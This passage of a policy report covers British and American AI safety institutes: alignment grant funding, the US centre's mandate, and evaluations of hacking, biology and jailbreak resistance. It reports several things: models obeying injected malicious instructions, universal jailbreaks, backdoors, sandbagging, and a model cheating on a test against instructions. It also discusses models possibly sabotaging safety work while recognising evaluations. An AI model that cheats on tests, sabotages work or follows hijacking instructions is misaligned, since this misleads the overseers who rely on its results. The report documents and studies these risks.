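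Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make training more predictable. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, and with current optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The researchers will test it at a meaningful scale and try to make it faster by changing the attention blocks of transformers, the design behind most language models. They will then study whether predictability gives researchers any control over training, such as a way to steer it away from simple, misaligned solutions. The work is far from producing a method that a company could use, but it addresses the claim in the debate safety case with the least mathematical support, which is that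 training reaches the solution the theory predicts.

All three are speculative, and a government office that had to show results within a year would probably not have chosen them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* defends such grants by arguing that companies have no special advantage in conceptual and theoretical work. It adds that outside research would be especially valuable if the methods companies now rely on stopped working for more capable systems.

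### Whose money it is

In February 2026, UK AISI and the government said that £27 million was available. In June, the fund's website still described "a global fund of over £27 million". By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the fund had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

These are most likely the same £27 million at different stages. OpenAI wrote in February that its contribution would increase the number of projects the fund could support "in the current round", which suggests that the new money was meant for the first round. The average grant also fits, since £27 million shared among 60 projects is £450,000 each, near the middle of the usual range. If so, the first round used up the whole fund, and a second would have needed new contributions.

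Teams must reach their milestones before they receive the money they were awarded. The total may also include the computing credits, in which case the cash amount is smaller. Resolution, a non-profit that several of the institute's alignment researchers joined in 2026, puts the fund at £30 million, which may be a rounded figure.

UK AISI has published amounts for only two of the partners, OpenAI and AWS. The rest of this table is arithmetic.

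| Part of the fund | £ million |
|---|---|
| At the launch in July 2025 | over 15 |
| Of this, AWS computing credits, if the total includes them | up to 5 |
| Added in February 2026 | 12 |
| Of this, OpenAI | 5.6 |
| Of this, everyone else (12 − 5.6) | 6.4 |
| Total | 27 |

The British public contributors at the launch were the institute; UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most government money for science; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk projects. The other early backers were the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation; the companies AWS and Anthropic; and the private funders Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft joined, along with Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.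 Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant, so it may not have added any money of its own.

Unless Britain increased its contribution in February, its share of the £27 million total can't be much more than the launch figure of £15 million, or 56%. If that figure included the full £5 million in computing credits, the limit falls to about £10 million, or 37%. Canada, Anthropic and the private funders presumably contributed too, which would make the British share lower still. It would therefore be wrong to count the whole £27 million as British government spending on alignment research.

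### Company money

OpenAI's £5.6 million is 21% of the fund. If the AWS credits are counted at full value, OpenAI and AWS could together account for 39%, excluding any contributions from Anthropic or Microsoft. UK AISI's grants are therefore partly funded by companies whose models it tests, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the new pledges to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A more specific worry is that donors could influence which projects win grants, or that the institute could become reluctant to publish bad news about its donors.

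OpenAI replied that its money did not influence the selection of projects and only paid for more of the proposals that had already passed review. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025 and decisions were due in November, but OpenAI did not announce its grant until February.

That reply doesn't cover Anthropic and AWS, which supported the fund before anyone applied. Under the grant notice, companies applying for money would also face additional terms "according to the requirements of our coalition of funding partners". So the partners set some conditions, at least for commercial applicants. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they vetoed or requested a project.

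The research doesn't look like work a company ordered. The institute's alignment team had published reasons why training AI systems to supervise one another might fail for more capable models, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that all the leading companies plan to use this kind of supervision. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that safety work inside AI companies is fairly narrow, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers might find strategies the companies miss. OpenAI makes nearly the same case for its donation. The company would benefit if outsiders solved a problem it had neglected, so the money could be useful even if OpenAI gave it out of self-interest.

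The concern about testing is harder to dismiss, but the donation adds little to it. The institute already depended on these companies for early access to their models, and that access is worth more to the institute than the £5.6 million donation. The money also goes to outside researchers, not to the institute's testers.

A separate conflict of interest, closer to the selection of grants, is that Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board and the non-profit he founded received a grant. The board's published role is to guide the fund's direction, and other experts reviewed the proposals, but UK AISI did not say in its announcement whether he had stayed out of the decision.

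### The fund beside other British spending

The institute has two other grant programmes. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the institute's first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, as support for society's resilience to AI in places such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. The institute chose 20 projects for the scheme in April 2025. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that the Challenge Fund of March 2025, which also covers resilience, totals £5 million.

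| Programme | Largest usual grant | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £1 million | over £27 million, including partners' money |
| Challenge Fund | £200,000 | £5 million |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £200,000 | at most £4 million (20 × £200,000) |

The Alignment Project is three times the size of the other two programmes combined. In British public money alone, alignment received up to 1.7 times as much as the other programmes if the upper limit of £15 million is used, and about the same if the figure is £10 million. Part of the Challenge Fund also goes to oversight and control, which count as work on misalignment. So the institute favoured alignment in its grants, but much of alignment's lead came from other funders.

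The British contribution is fairly small compared with the institute's own budget of £66 million a year, the figure before the budget decisions of autumn 2026. The upper limit of £15 million would be 23% of one year's budget, and £10 million would be 15%. If teams spend the money over two years, the yearly shares are half that. UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency presumably paid from their own budgets, which would reduce the institute's part further.

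The fund was large, however, by the standards of alignment research. When the fund opened, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder in the area, had given to technical work on alignment and oversight the previous year. £15 million is about $20 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant ($7.5 million for £5.6 million). Tom Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit in February 2026, questioned whether even the enlarged fund could keep pace with the growth of the AI industry.

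### The missing second round

The government said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, and the fund's website still said so in March. By August the website said that UK AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The institute's list of blog posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, included nothing about a second round as of 26 October.

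The notice included no reason for the change. If the first round had used up the £27 million, the institute would have had to raise money again. It had also lost some of the people who ran the fund. Irving left and founded Resolution with two other members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, with more of the team to follow. Either the need for money or the departures could explain the change, but neither the institute nor Resolution has connected the departures with the second round.

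Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute's team had bet on "field building", or bringing more people into alignment research, while the new organisation, Resolution, is "pivoting more to the machines". It wants AI systems to do much of the research. He argued that theory suits this better than experiments do because a computer can check a proof. Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time, since models make mistakes that are hard to catch when the work depends on judgement.

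Resolution's first grant was much larger than the British fund. The non-profit's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million from the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, with another $52 million to follow if Resolution hires well and needs the computing power. At the same exchange rate, the $108 million alone is about £81 million, or three times the whole Alignment Project. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, whereas the British fund made its first awards almost seven months after its launch.

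The private money doesn't replace the public fund, though. Resolution will spend most of it on its own staff, which it expects to reach 40 to 80 people within two years, and only a small part on grants to others. It doesn't currently plan to hire early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring, and it warned that its recruitment might leave them with fewer opportunities. The Alignment Project was open to people just starting to explore the subject, and it paired shortlisted applicants with an experienced researcher to help with their proposals.

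## The American centre and its mandate for demonstrable security risks

Since June 2025 the American centre's job has been to test AI models for dangers to national security, chiefly cyber attack and biological and chemical weapons, and to compare American models with foreign ones. Every evaluation of an individual model on its list of updates since then has been of a Chinese model, with American models included for comparison. The centre's mandate mentions neither alignment nor loss of control, and it has no published counterpart to Britain's Alignment Project. It does some work related to misalignment, but as part of incident response and developing methods for testing models.

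### A new name and a new brief

The June 2025 change nearly took a milder form. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that "safety" would stay in the name. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Earlier that year the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office.

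Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Since the institute had no power to regulate anyone, the complaint makes more sense as an attack on the previous administration's AI policy in general.

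The earlier institute had no clear brief on misalignment either. The closest item in its 2023 task list was the phrase "emerging AI risks". According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in March 2024 that its work centred on reducing the risks of models and on watermarks that distinguish synthetic content from real. In 2025 the institute therefore lost an open-ended phrase that could have covered misalignment, but no stated task on it.

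### The six clauses

Under the first clause of the new mandate, the centre is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. The corresponding task in 2023 also covered safety.

Under the second clause, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of "AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security". It is supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

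Under the third clause, the centre assesses what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and who is ahead in the international competition. This is mostly economic and strategic intelligence. A Chinese model can be cheap, popular and good at mathematics without being misused or misaligned.

The fourth clause covers security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour. A backdoor in a model is a hidden tendency that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a coding model might write sound code for most customers but leave a security hole whenever the code mentions a certain government agency. Looking for a backdoor is technically close to alignment evaluation, because testers look for behaviour that the model normally doesn't show. But a backdoor is a form of misuse,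 because somebody put it there. The clause is also limited to adversaries' systems, so it wouldn't cover an American model that had developed a hidden tendency by accident, although the department's introduction promised to identify "vulnerabilities and threats" in American systems too.

Under the fifth clause, the centre coordinates its tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Under the sixth, it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and works to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The earlier institute also worked with other governments, but Nextgov described its aim as a level playing field for companies.

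The sixth clause is in tension with the second because, if the centre published a serious fault it found in an American model, foreign regulators could use the finding to justify the rules that the centre is meant to resist. There is no evidence that the centre has withheld a result for this reason, but the mandate gives it a motive to do so.

### What counts as demonstrable

The department did not define "demonstrable", but in the ordinary sense a risk is demonstrable if somebody can show it. For example, a tester can put a model in a simulated network and watch it break into a server, or ask it how to make a dangerous chemical and have a chemist check the answer. The words "such as" leave the list of examples open, so the centre could add other risks without a new mandate.

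The word "demonstrable" does not exclude misalignment either. Apollo Research demonstrated a kind of misalignment at Bletchley with its simulated share trader. An agent that attacked a real company without instructions to do so would demonstrate it even more plainly.

The American centre's mandate excludes dangers that so far rest only on argument. The British alignment team is largely concerned with systems more capable than any that exist, and nobody can test how those systems will behave. Rare behaviour is also difficult to demonstrate. If a model sabotages its task once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts has a 99% chance of finding no sabotage.

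The word "capabilities" in the sentence before is probably a tighter restriction, because alignment evaluations don't measure capabilities. The clause would cover a test of whether a model could copy itself to another server, but only on a generous reading would it include a test of whether the model tends to try.

Misuse risks are also easier to demonstrate because testers can ask a developer for a version of the model without its safeguards and measure the most help it could give an attacker. To test alignment in the same way, they would need a version that behaves as it would if it believed nobody was watching, which a developer cannot supply on request. A preference for demonstrable risks therefore favours work on misuse, even though the wording is neutral between misuse and alignment.

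### The second renaming

By October 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its web page of the same name, NIST kept all six clauses but replaced "AI" with "SI" and references to one of its laboratories with "NIST staff". The phrase about demonstrable risks is unchanged.

The centre most likely adopted its new name in late September or October. It was still using the name CAISI in August, and in October it published guidance under the new name on handling incidents during training and testing. In between, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications.

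For now, the order defines the new term as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the change does not affect what the centre tests. Officials have 60 days to develop a possible new definition. A definition limited to the most advanced systems could narrow the centre's mandate.

### Agreements and unpublished tests

In August 2024 the earlier institute signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that the centre had since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

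According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements let the government test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, though NIST described no specific classified test. Under the 2025 mandate, the centre leads only unclassified evaluations, so classified work presumably depends on its partners.

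NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not released. The centre has published only a handful. Some of the unpublished ones may have examined models for misalignment, but NIST's description mentions only capabilities, national security and international competition.

Neither the Commerce Department's statement on the centre nor NIST's page gives its budget or number of staff. If Transformer's unofficial figure of roughly $15 million for 2026 is right, the centre's budget is about a sixth of the British institute's.

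The centre's recruitment also reflects its priorities. Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, reported that the centre was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, computational and structural biologists, and specialists in measuring AI systems. It had offices in San Francisco and Washington, and would also take guest researchers and work with non-profits.

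The possible projects included:

- testing models for jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's refusals) and prompt injections;
- evaluating models in cyber security, biology and chemistry;
- following the progress of foreign models, including any political bias in them;
- writing voluntary guidelines and improving the methods of evaluation.

NIST's list does not include alignment research, but NIST did not present it as complete. An AI researcher hired to work on evaluation methods could also still work on misalignment.

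NIST's list of updates also includes work that has little to do with misuse or misalignment. The centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before agencies purchase it. It also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. NIST published a paper arguing that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results, because the validity of a score depends on that model.

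### Tests of Chinese models

#### DeepSeek

The centre published its first large comparison in September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber security, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

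In one security test, the centre exposed agents working in a simulated environment to malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on the advanced American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also found four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models' answers.

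Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates", but at least one of the published findings was less impressive than it looked. NIST reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out that this came from comparing V3.1, a huge model, with the relatively small GPT-5-mini. The centre chose to compare them because they performed about equally well, but the result doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general.

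The next comparison, unlike the previous one, favoured DeepSeek on price. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks. The centre had fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. Whatever the political purpose of these reports, the centre does publish findings that favour a Chinese company.

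To compare general ability, the centre used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. The centre finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the capabilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

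GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that the DeepSeek model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The centre concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek itself had chosen, the gap was about two months.

#### GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out in June 2026. The full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, also gives results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models. The scores in the table are percentages.

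| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known software flaws into attacks | no result | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hard capture-the-flag challenges | 32 (estimate) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
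| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models nearly matched the American ones on science questions but fell well behind on cyber attack and on PortBench. The centre built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained on the answers.

Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber security it was close to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, so the gap was smaller for a government worried about cyber attacks.

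The centre also tested safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyber attacks, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that the centre gave it to work on as an agent. Those tasks were phrased as technical work, so the refusals evidently depended on an attacker admitting to bad intentions. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The centre did not check whether those answers were accurate, so the test measured only the model's willingness to help.

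GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks took control of it through emails, calendar entries or documents. When an automated system adapted attacks to the model, they worked sooner than they did against American closed models but later than against other open ones. The centre cautioned that resistance to jailbreaks offers limited protection when users can remove a model's refusals.

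#### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for making the weights public. The assessment covers only cyber security.

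ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The American centre's own report had given GLM-5.2 about 21% on this test, so small differences between scores mean little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which attackers can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

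The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

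One success in ten is still significant for an open-weight model, because an attacker can run it repeatedly with nobody watching. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying in their test. However, the test was easier than a real attack because the simulated network had no defenders, alarms had no consequences, and the designers had made sure that a route to the target existed.

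Like other tests of autonomous hacking, this one does not show whether the model would start an attack unasked. Neither do the cyber tests in the DeepSeek and GLM reports, and none of those reports includes an alignment evaluation. Much of their content is about price, mathematics or political bias, which have more to do with competition with China than with misuse or misalignment.

The centre tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, after its release in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that NIST considered it the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber security, about four months behind the leading American models.

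### Work closer to misalignment

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, contains the best evidence that the American government also cares about misalignment. It recommends a research programme on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its output), control and robustness. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, would lead the programme, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. The plan also includes a hackathon, which CAISI would help organise, where academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

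The plan justifies this research by the needs of users such as the armed forces. Even experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it risky to rely on one where lives are at stake. A general who can't predict what a system will do has much the same problem as an alignment researcher. The centre has only a supporting role, though, and the passage recommends the research but provides no money for it. Smith counted seventeen tasks for the centre under the plan, so this was a small part of its work. The centre has published the most results from its evaluation of Chinese models, which NIST said the plan had also ordered.

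The plan also calls for limiting the damage to critical services "if systems fail", in a passage quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST staff members. NIST, including the centre, is to work with the AI and cyber security industries so that standards and response frameworks cover AI. The passage does not name misalignment but covers it, because a hospital whose scheduling system fails needs a response whether the cause was an intruder, a software fault or an agent acting against its instructions.

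The centre has also published a research post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". An agent cheats when it gets a good score in a way the testers did not intend, such as finding the answer online when the task was to work it out. The Straits Times described an example from the security firm Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3 separately. Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached the right answers that way.

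Such behaviour is a mild form of misalignment. It also distorts tests for misuse because it can make a model look more capable than it is, the opposite of what sandbagging does. A centre that measured only cyber skills would still have to detect cheating to trust its results. The post is evidence that the centre studies at least one kind of unintended behaviour, but the centre could have written it simply because it needs accurate scores.

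NIST's page on the centre, its list of updates and Smith's account of the recruitment drive all make no mention of a grant for alignment research or a team working on it. The centre could have alignment researchers it has not announced, and other federal agencies may fund the subject. But the British institute advertised for its alignment team and named projects that won its grants, and nothing comparable is on public record for the American centre.

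### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group led from the White House that will examine the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend how the federal government should respond. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. TechRadar reported that its subjects include cyber security, biosecurity and standards, and that it will review how AI companies report breaches and hacks.

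The first three subjects overlap with the centre's mandate. The fourth could include misalignment, because a company's own AI agents may cause a breach, as may outside attackers. TechRadar linked the force's creation to pressure from lawmakers and AI executives, and to what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had proved able to do with cyber tools. The force was created after a White House meeting at which AI leaders signed voluntary commitments to evaluate their models internally, admit outside auditors and have their boards oversee the risks.

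The force has 120 days to produce its recommendations, so they would be due around the beginning of February 2027. Its charter allows the government to extend the work or transfer it to another body. TechRadar's report dates from the start of that period and contains no findings.

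## What the British institute tests and publishes

UK AISI publishes capability evaluations, which measure how well models hack, answer scientific questions and guide laboratory work. Since November 2025 it has also published alignment evaluations, which give models an opportunity to work against the people they are supposed to help. By mid-2026 the leading models could take over a simulated company network by themselves, and none had sabotaged its work unprompted in the alignment evaluations. The sabotage result is much weaker evidence than the hacking result, because models can tell the alignment evaluations from real work.

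### A simulated attack on a company network

The Last Ones is the simulated company network that the British and American institutes used to test Kimi K3. Experts built weaknesses into the machines on its four sub-networks so that an attacker could get from one to the next. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. The steps form a chain, so an agent that fails at one may get no further.

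A run is one attempt by one agent. The agent is given access to the network and told to attack it, then works without help. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The institute scores each run by the number of steps the agent completes, and usually averages the scores from ten runs. It also counts the runs in which the agent completes all 32 steps.

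Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it finished in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

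The figures for GPT-5.5 differ slightly. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a web summary of the institute's first tests of the model, reports two complete attacks in ten. But a difference of one success means little with so few runs. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the improvement in Mythos Preview on this test could be partly luck.

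Cooling Tower, the institute's other simulated network, provides better evidence of an improvement. It includes industrial control systems as well as an office network. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. The institute pointed out that its estimate of what AI can do can change with a later version of the same model, so a single test before release soon goes out of date.

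Neither network has any defenders. UK AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The institute planned to add defenders and monitoring to later versions of the test, partly because undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

After evaluating GPT-5.5, the institute concluded that hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer can't avoid the ability just by not training for it.

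### How fast hacking ability is growing

The institute measures the pace of progress with shorter tasks that each test particular skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. It estimates how long every task would take a human expert, and has timed experts on more than a third of them. It then uses a model's success rates to calculate a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

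To find the trend, the institute takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 the institute estimated d at 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The time horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, which is close to the February estimate.

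Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of the institute's trends. UK AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because it was running out of difficult tasks. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks would take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt.

Those results came from a test that limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the allowance on The Last Ones. Without a limit, the models would fail too rarely for the institute to calculate a time horizon. The published time horizons are therefore too low. The growth rate is probably too low as well, since newer models benefit more than older ones from a larger allowance.

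The institute also measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. It considers the delay important because defenders can use it to prepare, and a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models. By July 2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

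The newer estimate is based on two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the short tasks, as in the American centre's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind. On The Last Ones, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it was new. The institute gave less weight to the simulated networks because it had only a few of them and couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

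A model's price may matter as much to an attacker as its ability. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone using the DeepSeek model could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help with an attack the model completes occasionally, but not much with one it can never complete.

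The institute warned that the gap might change after the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some evidence on this came in July, when Kimi K3 succeeded once on The Last Ones, three months after Mythos Preview first did.

### Chemistry and biology

Most of UK AISI's public results on chemistry and biology come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The institute combined the results, left out the names of the models and withheld the details of the high-risk tasks.

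The simplest tests are two private sets of more than 280 questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates or similar experience got 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. In biology, the models did about 40% worse than the experts in 2022 and overtook them in early 2024. By 2025 the best model did about 60% better than the experts, which would be a score of roughly 61%. The models' lead in chemistry was smaller.

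To test practical skill as well as knowledge, the institute examined whether models could write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute checked a selection in a laboratory. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols with either an AI model or only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean a success rate of about 54% in the group with the model.

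By 2025, every leading model the institute tested gave better advice than human experts on experiments that had gone wrong, and the best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts. In mid-2025, models also overtook the experts on questions that included laboratory photographs.

The evidence on what novices can do in the laboratory is more limited. The institute reported that novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed, but it did not publish success rates with this claim. People who consulted the model more may also have been more careful or more determined, so the link doesn't prove that the model caused their success. The models themselves could not complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

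These results matter for misuse only if people can get past the safeguards. The institute found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. But the best safeguards had become much harder to beat. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. Protection was usually weaker against other kinds of misuse, where companies had put in less effort. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

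In October 2026 UK AISI published two studies of specialised AI models for biology. The first tested whether developers could make open-weight protein models safer by leaving certain data out of their training. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had described early signs that this could work, but it did not know how precisely the method would remove harmful abilities while leaving useful ones. The new study found the method effective and selective for protein models. However, the protection might not survive if someone fine-tunes the model by training it further on their own data. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

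The second study concerned biological AI tools that their developers share only with approved users. The institute tested whether coding agents could rebuild published tools from limited information, such as a scientific paper. If they could, restricting access to the original would offer less protection, because an attacker with a good coding agent could make a copy. The institute did not say in its summary whether the agents succeeded.

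### Would a model sabotage safety research?

A good result is harder to interpret in an alignment evaluation than in a hacking test, where one complete attack proves that the model can carry it out. Even many runs without sabotage don't prove that a model would never commit it.

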